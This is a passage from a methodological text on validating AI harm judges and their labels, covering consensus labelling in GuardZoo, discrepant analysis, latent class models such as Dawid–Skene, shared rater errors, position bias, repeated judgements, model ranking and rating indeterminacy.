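A team can save even more human effort by having several AI models label everything and asking people to decide only when the models disagree. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* to build GuardZoo, a dataset for training and testing classifiers that screen conversations for harm. They took 32,460 items from nine existing datasets and had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic label each one as safe or unsafe. For unsafe items, the models also chose from 15 categories of harm. All three models gave exactly the same answer for 20,133 items, and that answer became the label. People decided the remaining 12,327.

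The paper calls GuardZoo human-annotated, but people decided only 38% of its final labels. Mo and colleagues chose models from three companies to reduce the influence of any one company's habits. That does not protect against biases that all three share, like those Le Jeune and colleagues found in ratings of stereotypes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides more direct evidence from harm judges. It compared four judges with human labels and found that the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on some kinds of request. When three of the judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time, although even the weakest judge was right on about half of all responses. The three models behind GuardZoo probably share fewer errors, because the judges in the paper were older and specialised and the responses were unusually hard to judge, but only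 a human check of the three models' unanimous labels could establish how many errors they share.

GuardZoo's rule may also leave more missed harms than false alarms unchecked. For the models to agree that an item is unsafe, their categories must match too, but a "safe" label has no categories to match. Some false alarms will therefore go to a person because the categories differ, while a harmful item that all three models label "safe" keeps that label without review.

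If 3% of the unanimous labels were wrong, that would be about 600 labels, or 1.9% of the dataset. A classifier that shares the three models' mistakes would be marked correct on all of them, while a perfect classifier would lose 1.9 points of accuracy. The classifiers that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned, including their own system, have accuracies from 86.3% to 89.2% in the paper's main test, so errors of this size could change the ranking. These classifiers were also trained on labels made in the same way, so they could have learned the same mistakes.

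Umemneku Chikere and colleagues use the term *differential verification* for medical studies that check some patients against a good reference and the rest against a weaker one. They found three statistical methods that try to correct for the resulting bias. A simpler remedy for GuardZoo would be to have people label 600 random items from the unanimous group. If they overturned 18 of the existing labels, the estimated error rate for that group would be 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.9% to 4.7%.

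Some teams use a single strong model, often called a *teacher*, to relabel a dataset and then train a smaller judge on the result. If they also test the judge on the teacher's labels, they measure only how well it copies the teacher. If the teacher were as accurate as the labeller in the running example, a judge that copied it perfectly would score 100% on both measures while making 335 mistakes. Having people review only the labels the teacher changed would miss the mistakes it shares with the original labellers, because it left those labels unchanged.

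### Labelling only what a judge has flagged

When harm is rare, most of the outputs that a judge passes are harmless, so labelling them can seem a waste of money. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored every response, and people labelled only the flagged responses, 6,642 in all. Some experiments had produced up to 10,000 responses to a single request, so the researchers expected that labelling the rest would use up their budget and reveal few mistakes.

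The labellers called 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The March 2026 preprint swaps the percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless. By these counts, only 22% of the flags were correct. This share is the judge's *precision*, and labels on flagged outputs are enough to estimate it.

They are not enough to estimate sensitivity, which also depends on the harms that the judge passed. In the running example, perfect labels on the 925 flagged outputs would show that 450 are harmful. The judge's sensitivity could still be almost anything:

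| Harmful outputs among the 9,075 passed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.0% | 4.5% |
| 50 (the true number) | 90% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 450 | 50% | 94.8% | 9.0% |
| 4,050 | 10% | 91.4% | 45.0% |

A team that labels only the flagged outputs can still estimate specificity fairly well if it has counted the passed outputs and knows from another source that harm is rare among them. Specificity then hardly changes with the exact number of harmful outputs that passed. Calculating sensitivity and specificity from the labelled outputs alone gives meaningless figures of 100% and zero, because the judge flagged all of those outputs.

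A judge can have high precision but low sensitivity, so it may look good if people label only the responses it flags. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, three general-purpose models had a precision between 81% and 94%, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the responses that annotators called harmful.

This also limits the correction that *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, which is to multiply the judge's flag rate by its precision. The correction removes false alarms but can't add missed harms. In the running example, 9.25% × 48.6% gives 4.5%, close to the true harm rate of 5%, because the judge misses few harms. The weakest model in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* already had a flag rate far below the labelled harm rate, so multiplying by precision would make the estimate even worse.

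Selecting outputs that one judge flagged also affects the results for other judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged and found them little better than chance. But StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in that set, and most of the easy ones, such as plain refusals, were missing. Suppose a second judge in the running example is as accurate as the first and repeats half of its false alarms. It passes 95% of all harmless outputs, but only 50% of the harmless outputs that the first judge flagged. The paper's result is therefore a reason for caution when judging flagged responses, but much weaker evidence of how the four judges would do on everything a model produces.

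### Re-checking some of the agreements

The bias disappears if reviewers also re-check a random sample of the agreements and the team weights each result by its sampling rate. The next table applies this to the judge with shared errors, for which discrepant analysis gave 98.1% and 97.6%. Reviewers who make no mistakes check every disagreement, 200 of the outputs that both judge and labeller flagged, and 600 of those that both passed. The counts are averages:

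| Cell | Outputs | Re-checked | Each stands for | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 686.5 | 200 | 3.4 | 127.2 | 436.5 |
| Only the judge flags | 238.5 | all | 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Only the labeller flags | 48.5 | all | 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Both pass | 9,026.5 | 600 | 15.0 | 2.4 | 36.5 |

The judge flagged the outputs in the first two rows, so it caught 436.5 + 13.5 = 450 harmful outputs. It passed the outputs in the last two rows, so it missed 13.5 + 36.5 = 50 harmful ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 450 ÷ 500, or 90%, and the same calculation for harmless outputs gives a specificity of 95%. Both figures are correct, even though the judge and the labeller share most of their errors.

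The weights are essential. If the team corrected the wrong labels it found in the two samples and left the other agreements as they were, the judge's apparent sensitivity would fall only from 98.1% to 97.5%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last row. Reviewers can expect to find only two or three harmful outputs among the 600, and each adds 15 to the estimated number of missed harms. If they find none, which happens about one time in eleven, the estimated sensitivity will be 97%. If they find five, it will be 84%. The approximate 95% interval for sensitivity is plus or minus eight points, no better than if the reviewers labelled 1,087 random outputs and the team ignored the first labels. The design does narrow the interval for specificity, from about 1.3 points either way to about 0.4. When the judge and the labeller share few errors, it also estimates sensitivity more precisely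 than a random sample does, because the disagreements then contain nearly all of the judge's misses.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues mention modified versions of discrepant analysis that re-check some agreements, but say more research is needed on whether these remove enough of the bias. The weighted version is unbiased in large samples if the reviewers label correctly and check a random sample from each cell. The first condition is demanding because even rare errors can bias the estimate. If the reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless outputs harmful, about 90 harmless outputs in the "both pass" cell are counted as harmful, and the judge's estimated sensitivity drops from 90% to 76%.

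A team that has labelled only flagged outputs can use the same approach by sampling the passed ones. If it labels 300 of the 9,075 passed outputs in the running example and finds no harm, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of them, or 91 outputs, are harmful. This would put the judge's sensitivity at 83% or higher. The method is much less useful when a judge flags only 30 outputs in 10,000, because 1% of the rest is about 100 outputs, more than three times the number flagged. The team could then sample more heavily from passed outputs that a second judge rates as suspicious, provided that every passed output has a known chance of selection and the results are weighted to account for those chances.

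Small validations don't need sampling. Timm and colleagues collected 720 labels for their 600 responses, so rechecking all 516 agreements would have taken less work than the first round.

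## Can human and AI labels both be treated as noisy readings of a hidden truth?

Most of the methods so far require the researcher to treat someone's labels, or at least that person's error rates, as correct. A *latent class model* instead treats the true status of each output as unobserved ("latent") and every label, human or AI, as an error-prone reading of it. People and AI judges are both *raters*, and the researcher uses the pattern of their agreements and disagreements to estimate the harm rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

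### From three labels to a probability of harm

The standard model assumes conditional independence. With π for the harm rate as before, and t equal to 1 if a rater says "harmful" and 0 if the rater says "harmless", the probability of a particular combination of labels from K raters is

P(t₁, …, t_K) = π × ∏ Se_k^(t_k) × (1 − Se_k)^(1 − t_k) + (1 − π) × ∏ (1 − Sp_k)^(t_k) × Sp_k^(1 − t_k)

The first term covers the case where the output is harmful, and the second covers the case where it is harmless. Multiplying these probabilities over all outputs gives the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimates are the harm rate and error rates that make the likelihood largest.

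Suppose two people and the judge from the running example label one output. The first person says "harmful", the second "harmless" and the judge "harmful". The two terms are

harmful: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.00405

harmless: 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.00138

The probability that the output is harmful is the first term divided by the sum of both, or 75%. Without the judge's verdict, the two people's labels would give 14%.

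That is true only if the judge's errors are independent of the first person's. If the judge shares those errors as much as in the earlier example of shared errors, the probability is about 15%. When the first person flags an output by mistake, the judge will probably flag it too, so its verdict adds almost no information.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The calculation above used error rates that a researcher normally doesn't have. If the true status of every output were known, counting would give the error rates. If the error rates were known, the formula would give the probable status of every output. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both by alternating between them. Their example was patient records, in which doctors' observations contain errors and nobody knows the correct entry. The algorithm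 works like this:

1. Guess each output's status, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count the harm rate and each rater's errors.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, counting an output with a 75% probability of harm as 0.75 of a harmful output and 0.25 of a harmless one.

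In the running example with two people and a judge whose errors are all independent, a majority vote labels about 522 outputs harmful. Scored against those labels, each person has a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 97.2%, and the judge has 90.7% and 95.2%. With these rates, the output that only the second person labeled harmless has a 78% probability of harm, whereas the majority vote treated it as certainly harmful. Further rounds bring the probability down to 75% and all the rates to their true values.

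Unlike a majority vote, the algorithm gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and it records how uncertain each output's label is. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Researchers therefore usually run it from several starting points. Asselineau and colleagues used 100 random ones for their campylobacter data.

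### How many raters does the model need?

With K raters there are 2^K possible combinations of labels. Their shares add up to 100%, so the data supply 2^K − 1 free frequencies, and the model can't have more unknowns than that. Each rater adds two unknowns, and the harm rate is one more:

| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one set of outputs | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one set | 7 | 7 |
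| Three raters, two of whom share errors | 7 | 9 |
| Four raters, one set | 15 | 9 |
| Two raters, two sets with different harm rates | 6 | 6 |

An ordinary validation has two raters, the judge and the labeller. Its table gives three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns, namely the harm rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity, so many different solutions fit the table equally well. In the running example, the true values are one solution, and another has a perfect labeller, a harm rate of 7.35% and a judge with 57.0% sensitivity and 94.5% specificity. Scoring the judge against the labels assumes the second solution. The correction with known error rates fixes the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, which leaves three unknowns for the three frequencies.

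Three raters are enough in principle to estimate the harm rate and each rater's error rates, but two solutions fit the labels equally well, one with harmful and harmless swapped. For example, the first solution might have a harm rate of 5% and a judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs and passes 95% of harmless ones. The second would then have a harm rate of 95% and a judge that flags 5% of harmful outputs and passes 10% of harmless ones. Researchers rule out the second by assuming that every rater flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones.

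Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two raters. The method applies both tests to two populations with different disease prevalences. Each population's table of results gives three free frequencies, so the two tables together give six, matching the six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates). For a harm judge, the two populations could be ordinary traffic, with 5% harmful outputs, and the half-harmful set. The method uses the difference in the judge's apparent sensitivity (57% and 87%) as evidence, because only one set of true error rates, apart from its mirror image, can produce both tables.

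Their method requires independent errors and the same error rates in both populations. If harm is more blatant in the half-harmful set, the judge and the labeller might each catch 98% of it there but only 90% in ordinary traffic. The method would then estimate the judge's sensitivity as 98% in both populations, and the harm rate of the traffic as 4.1% instead of the true 5%. These wrong values fit both tables perfectly, because the method estimates six unknowns from six frequencies.

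Researchers can also add information from outside the labels. In a Bayesian analysis, they do this with a *prior*, a probability distribution for an unknown before seeing the data. For example, they might use a prior under which the labeller's specificity is probably between 96% and 98%. If the data can't determine a quantity, its estimate depends on the prior however many outputs the team labels. A prior that is wrong by one percentage point can therefore distort the estimate as much as the same error in a correction.

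A small expert-verified subset is another source of information. The researcher knows whether each verified output is harmful, so its likelihood includes only the term for that class. The verified labels also rule out the mirror-image solution, in which the harmful and harmless classes are swapped.

### A perfect fit to the wrong answer

With three raters, the model has as many unknowns as frequencies, so it can usually reproduce the data exactly whether or not its assumptions are true. Suppose the judge shares the first person's errors as before, while the second person's errors are independent. Fitting the standard model to the average counts gives:

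| | True values | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| First person, sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 97% | 97% / 99.7% |
| Second person | 90% / 97% | 58% / 97% |
| Judge | 90% / 95% | 97% / 98% |

These estimates reproduce the number of outputs for all eight combinations of labels. The judge and the first person agree very often, and under a model that assumes independent errors, this can happen only if both are accurate. The second person, who often disagrees with them, therefore appears to miss two fifths of all harm, despite being exactly as accurate as the first.

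The fitted model's estimates for individual outputs can also be wrong. The first person and the judge flag about 286 outputs that the second person passes. The model gives each of these a 99.8% probability of being harmful, but only 15% of them are.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* to measure how much such errors matter. Four were similar blood tests, and the fifth, a culture, was independent of them. Each simulated data set had 500 patients, half of them infected. The blood tests' errors were related among the infected, among the uninfected, in both groups or in neither. The researchers generated 1,000 data sets for each of these four cases and analysed them with five models. One treated the culture as perfect, one assumed independence, and three allowed for dependence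 in one group or both.

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients but the model assumed independence, the interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. When the model used the correct dependence, the figure was 97%. The culture was the only test that shared no errors, yet its estimates were affected most. The model probably counted infected patients as uninfected when all four blood tests missed them, and then treated the culture's correct detections as false alarms. In a validation with four similar AI judges and one careful expert, the expert could look unreliable for the same reason.

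Assuming independence was still much better than treating the culture as perfect. The perfect-reference model understated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and its intervals for that specificity never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists. When there was no dependence, allowing for it among the infected reduced efficiency by at most 2%. The most general model reduced efficiency more for estimates of the culture's accuracy, and Keddie and colleagues had to discard 3% to 13% of its simulations because the computation had not converged properly.

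### Can researchers detect shared errors from the labels?

Keddie and colleagues told their models which tests might share errors. Researchers who don't know this often fit the independence model first and look for pairs of raters who agree more, or less, than it predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this practice. They simulated four tests, of which the first two shared errors among diseased patients. By varying the sample size from 500 to 5,000, as well as the prevalence, the accuracy of the tests and the strength of the dependence, they obtained 504 settings, and they generated 1,000 data sets for each. They then fitted the independence model and applied three common checks:

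| Check | Detects that something is wrong | Flags tests 1 and 2 (correct) | Flags tests 3 and 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlation | 74% | 12% | 65% |
| G² statistic | 65% | 10% | 50% |
| χ² statistic | 68% | 10% | 50% |

All three checks compare the observed data with what the fitted model predicts. They missed the problem in a quarter to a third of data sets, and when they flagged a pair, it was usually the wrong one. Stronger dependence made them less likely to flag the right pair.

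Okkaoglu and colleagues explain this with a setting in which half the patients are diseased and every test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If all errors were independent, every pair of tests would agree on 82% of patients. Tests 1 and 2 share errors, which raises their agreement to 87%. The independence model can nearly match that figure, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of these two tests and adjusting its other estimates. As a result, it predicts only 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, which actually agree on 82% of patients. The residual correlation check flagged tests 3 and 4 in 99.9% of these data sets and the correct pair, tests 1 and 2, in 0.1%.

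If tests 1 and 2 were AI judges and tests 3 and 4 were people, a researcher might conclude that the people shared errors. Adding a term for this to the model would not account for the errors the judges shared. The checks worked well in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but a researcher who already knew which raters were more accurate would have less need for the model.

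Larger samples make the checks more sensitive but also make wrong estimates look more certain. Across all settings, the independence model overstated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities only about 18% of the time, and about 5% with 5,000 patients.

Even models that allow for dependence between errors and fit about equally well can give different answers. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients with fever in Thailand. Three models with similar predictive performance put the sensitivity of culture at 60%, 74% and 67%, depending on whether they allowed the blood tests to share errors among the infected, the uninfected or both. The third model predicted slightly better than the other two.

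A bad fit therefore shows that something is wrong with a model, but a model can fit well and still be wrong. Researchers need a reason from outside the labels for deciding which raters may share errors, as Asselineau and colleagues had for their three antigen tests. AI judges, for example, might share errors because they have the same developer, training labels or prompt. Testing the fit also takes care when few outputs are harmful, because the usual significance tests are unreliable for sparse data. In the campylobacter study, 15 of the 32 possible combinations of results never occurred, and 84% of patients were negative on every test. The researchers therefore simulated 500 data sets from each model to find out how large a misfit chance alone would produce.

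### Is the hidden class really harm?

Asselineau and colleagues describe latent class models as "statistically defining" the true disease status. A critic can object that the likelihood uses only the labels, with no direct information about the disease or, for harm judges, the content policy. The "harmful" class is therefore whatever best explains the pattern of agreement. If the raters all react to rude language, the model may be identifying rudeness instead of harm.

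The class the model estimates can differ from harm even when nobody misunderstands the policy. In the earlier case, every rater catches the 400 blatant harms and has a 50% chance of catching each of the 100 subtle ones. With two people and a judge as raters, the standard model estimates a harm rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 97% for each rater, while the true figures are 5% and 90%. The model again fits the labels exactly, but its estimated class consists of the blatant harms and the subtle ones that most raters noticed.

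Defenders of the method can reply that expert-verified outputs tie the class to the policy. This works best if the experts check the outputs the model depends on most. In the shared-errors example, they could check 20 of the 286 outputs that only the second person passed. The fitted model implies that nearly all 20 are harmful, but the experts would find about three. In the example with subtle harms, about 1,010 outputs have exactly one "harmful" label. The model implies that only one of these is harmful, but about 38 are. Experts who checked 200 of them would find about seven.

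A random subset reveals much less. Among 500 random outputs in the second example, the experts would find about 25 harmful ones and the model predicts 22, a difference well within chance. Adding a few verified labels to a wrong model may not correct it, because thousands of unverified outputs can outweigh them in the likelihood. The verified labels also reflect only the experts' own reading of the policy, so any error the experts share with the other raters remains.

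### Separate channels for people and AI judges

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to comparisons in which people and AI judges decide whether response A is better, response B is better, or the two are tied. Each comparison has a hidden preference θ and a hidden tendency towards a tie, which together determine the probabilities of the three verdicts. Each person has a *confusion matrix*, a table giving the probability of each label for each underlying verdict, which extends sensitivity and specificity to three categories.

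AI judges get a different kind of error, a *position bias* β towards the response they see first. The method shows every pair to the judge in both orders. In the model, the log-odds of preferring A over B are

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when B comes first

Adding the results from the two orders cancels the position bias, and subtracting them cancels the preference between the responses. With only one order, nobody could tell whether a response was favoured for its quality or its position.

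The first test used 1,000 artificial comparisons with two simulated people and two simulated judges. BayesJudge estimated a position bias of 0.01 for the judge designed to have none and 1.40 for the biased one. It also came close to both people's confusion matrices. The second test used SummEval, a collection of human ratings of text summaries, with three experts, five crowd workers and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The researchers hid one person's labels on the test items and predicted them from the other raters:

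| Labels used for the prediction | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 44% | 69% |
| AI judge only | 60% | 39% |
| Both | 65% | 42% |

In the table, the inferred hidden verdict resembles the opinion of the crowd workers, who are in the majority, but moves towards the experts' opinion when the AI judge is added. Zhang and colleagues call this trade-off structural. If adding one rater can change what the hidden verdict represents, a team can't assume that it represents the policy.

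These experiments did not test BayesJudge on harm labels, and a judge that labels one output at a time has no position bias. A similar design might work for other known weaknesses, for instance by showing a judge the same answer with and without an added apology. The model has no term for errors that people and AI judges share, because it relates their labels only through the comparison itself. The researchers also acknowledge that they leave out influences such as response length.

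### Asking the same judge ten times

A cheap way to get more labels is to ask one judge the same question repeatedly, since its answers can vary. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, examined whether these repeats can replace independent raters. Seven openly available models judged whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions was correct, ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgements in all. The researchers treated the human labels as the truth.

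The repeats were far from independent. If two verdicts on the same item have a correlation of ρ, then N verdicts are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. Asking more often hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

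A model that treats the ten verdicts as independent counts the judge's consistency as accuracy. It understated the judge's total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

Zhang and Martinez replace it with a *beta-binomial* model. Each item has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. Its average depends on whether the answer is really correct, and one extra parameter describes the correlation. Estimating this parameter generally takes at least five verdicts per item. The new intervals contained the false-acceptance rate calculated from human labels in 90% of cases on the balanced half of the benchmark,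 but in only 57% on the harder half. Most of the failures on the harder half involved judges no better than chance. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 or more, the model still understated the total error rate by 10 to 20 points.

The method has to infer how often a judge is wrong from the spread of that judge's own answers. If a harm judge passes every request for a pirated film all ten times, its answers look the same as ten correct verdicts on harmless requests. The method can allow for such errors only through the shape it assumes for the distribution, and that assumption can't show which outputs the errors affect.

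Correct labels for a tenth of the items made the estimated share of correct answers much more accurate. Where the judge was better than chance, the average error fell from 12 percentage points to 3. The researchers had chosen these items to match the true mix of right and wrong answers, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. The labels did not help the model decide which of the remaining answers were correct. For teams that have a random sample of correct labels and only need an overall rate, Zhang and Martinez recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, which make weaker assumptions.

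### Ranking models without knowing the judge's accuracy

Sometimes a team only wants to know which of several models produces the most harm. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) examine when a judge's scores can rank the models without any correct labels. They represent the mix of scores the judge gives each model as a point in a simplex, which is a line segment for two possible scores and a triangle for three. The judge's error rates determine the corners of a smaller segment or triangle inside it, and a model's position within that smaller figure corresponds to its true mix of scores.

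With two scores, such as harmful and harmless, a judge ranks models correctly by harm rate if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. In the running example, the share of a model's outputs that the judge flags is 5% plus 0.85 times the model's harm rate. A model with a higher harm rate therefore always has a higher flag rate, even if nobody knows the values 5% and 0.85.

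The condition about equal error rates can easily fail. Suppose a second model has a harm rate of 3% but often writes long warnings about dangerous subjects, so the judge wrongly flags 8% of its harmless outputs. The judge then flags 10.5% of the second model's outputs and 9.25% of the first model's, so the safer model appears more harmful.

When a judge's scale has three or more scores, its results don't always show which model is worse, even if its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a judge scores outputs as 1 (harmless), 2 (partly harmful) or 3 (seriously harmful). It gives model X these scores 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, and model Y 10%, 85% and 5%. If the judge is always right, Y is worse, with an average of 1.95 against 1.90. If the judge gives a 2 to a fifth of the seriously harmful outputs and makes no other mistakes, X is worse, with a true average of 2.00 against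 1.96. Collecting more scores from this judge would not show which explanation is correct.

Vossler and colleagues therefore set priors on the judge's accuracy and on how much that accuracy varies between models, then check whether changing the priors changes the ranking. They tested this on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, conversation and summarisation, none of which measures harm. Allowing the judge's error rates to differ between models hardly changed the rankings on three benchmarks, but the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH.

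The method's main benefit was more realistic uncertainty estimates. On MMLU Pro, its 95% intervals contained every model's true rank, while intervals that allowed only for sampling error did so for 47% of models. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 74% and 37%, although the "true" ranks there came from an AI judge that had seen the reference solutions. The method's estimated rankings were only slightly better than those from averaging the judges' scores, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they were no better.

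## What if labellers disagree because there is no single right answer?

For some outputs, the labelling policy permits either label, which researchers call *rating indeterminacy*. Two labellers can then disagree without either being wrong. Latent class models and the simpler corrections don't allow for this, because they assume that every output is either harmful or harmless. A label is defensible if a careful reader could arrive at it, and wrong if the policy and the facts rule it out. If a validation accepts only one of two defensible labels, it marks the judge wrong for giving the other.

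### Cases that a policy leaves open

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* identifies two reasons why a labelling task may have no single right answer. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". If a chatbot drafts the message "you're dead when I see you", a labeller who sees only those words can't tell whether it's a threat or a joke between friends. A rule against "offensive language" is vague because, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, it doesn't settle whether quoting such language for teaching is a violation.

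Oesterling and colleagues also found two situations in the DICES conversations that the policy didn't cover clearly. In the first, the user said something harmful and the chatbot changed the subject. Safety experts labelled these responses safe, but some raters labelled them unsafe because the chatbot seemed to accept the statement. The researchers think these raters had a point. In the second, the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue.

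Short policies leave many such gaps. According to Berlin and Swanda, one-paragraph definitions don't settle how to treat fiction with no real target, hostility towards an AI, breaches of civil regulations, or security questions whose answers could help attackers or defenders. Even their own company's documents contradicted each other on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment.

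People may also interpret a policy the same way but weigh the harms differently. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot later spoke kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. One explanation is that the younger raters cared more about correcting a falsehood, while the older ones cared more about staying friendly.

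Oesterling and colleagues warn that unclear wording and conflicting values are hard to separate. They mention a policy under which outputs should encourage freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood". Making this wording more precise would mean choosing whose understanding of those values counts.

### A judge without mistakes that scores 90%

Suppose that of 100 outputs, 30 are clearly harmful, 50 are clearly harmless and 20 permit either label. A labeller who never gives a wrong label still has to choose one for each output, and marks 10 of the 20 open ones as harmful. The judge never gives a wrong label either, and its choices on the open outputs are unrelated to the labeller's. If it flags half of them, the average result is:

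| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 35 | 5 |
| Judge passes | 5 | 55 |

The researcher counts 10 errors, although neither the judge nor the labeller made any. The judge's apparent sensitivity is 87.5% and its apparent specificity is 91.7%. The error count could have ranged from 0, if the judge had happened to make the same choices as the labeller, to 20, if it had always made the opposite choice.

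A second judge might get five of the clear outputs wrong but match the labeller on all the open ones. It would agree with 95% of the labels, so a team choosing the judge with the highest agreement would prefer it to the judge that made no mistakes.

Collecting more votes on each output doesn't solve this. Suppose 70% of labellers would mark any given open output as harmful. A judge that passes all 20 open outputs disagrees with a single labeller on 14 of them on average, but with the majority of a large group on all 20. The majority vote shows more reliably what most labellers prefer, but the policy still permits the other answer.

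The harm rate of this set also varies, from 30% if the open outputs count as harmless to 50% if they count as harmful. The effect can also be large when harm is rare. If either label is correct for 500 of the 9,500 outputs that the running example treats as harmless, the harm rate is anywhere from 5% to 10%. If the judge and the labeller never give a wrong label, but each flags a random half of the open outputs, the judge's apparent sensitivity would be 83%.

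### Forced choices and response sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace the problem to the way researchers collect labels. Most validations use a *forced choice*, in which the rater has to pick one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. If the options are "harmful" and "harmless", a response set can contain either or both, but a forced choice can't record both.

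Their model describes how a person arrives at a forced choice. Each rater has a stable response set, meaning the options that this person would consistently accept when working carefully. Inattention may change the set that the rater actually reports. The rater then picks one option from it. In matrix form,

forced-choice shares = F × E × stable response-set shares

E contains the probability that a rater reports each set, given their stable set, and F contains the probability that they pick each option, given the set they reported. The model therefore separates mistakes (E) from the arbitrary choice between two acceptable labels (F).

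Suppose 100 careful people rate one output. Twenty accept only "harmful", 20 accept only "harmless" and 60 accept both. If 30% of those 60 pick "harmful" when they have to choose, the forced choices are 20 + 18 = 38 for "harmful" and 62 for "harmless". Researchers can combine these ratings in several ways:

| What the researcher keeps | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of forced choices | harmless |
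| Distribution of forced choices | 38% harmful, 62% harmless |
| Most common response set | both labels |
| Share of people who accept each label | harmful 80%, harmless 80% |

On another output, 38 people might accept only "harmful" and 62 only "harmless", with nobody accepting both. Their forced choices would be identical to the first group's, even though most of the first group would accept either label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many response-set distributions can produce the same forced choices, so collecting more forced choices can't reveal which distribution is the true one.

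### How the agreement measure selects the judge

The same gap can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. For example, two judges might each rate the first output many times. Judge A accepts each label as often as people do, but when it accepts both, it picks "harmful" 90% of the time. Judge B never accepts both labels, and it picks "harmful" 38% of the time.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
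| Majority of forced choices | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| Forced choices for "harmful" | 38% | 74% | 38% |
| Accept "harmful" | 80% | 80% | 38% |
| Accept "harmless" | 80% | 80% | 62% |

Judge B matches people perfectly on both forced-choice measures, and judge A matches them perfectly on response sets. If a company wants to block any output that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful, it should block this one, but only judge A would lead it to do so.

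Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice. They built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Commercial models rated each item ten times as a forced choice and ten times as a response set. For each agreement measure, the researchers compared the judge that scored best with the judge that did best on two practical tasks. These were content filtering, where a judge should allow or block the same outputs as people do, and prevalence estimation, where it should find the same share of outputs with a given property as people do.

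The datasets contain only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a probability, β, that someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied β over the range they had measured in the models. For fluency in SummEval, the collection of rated summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

In the latest version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, judges selected with forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version, which covers eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best for fluency on one measure that compares distributions of forced choices, but its estimate of how many summaries were fluent was 28 percentage points more biased than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the least biased judge. By contrast, on a logical inference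 dataset, the judge selected with Cohen's kappa was the best at estimating prevalence.

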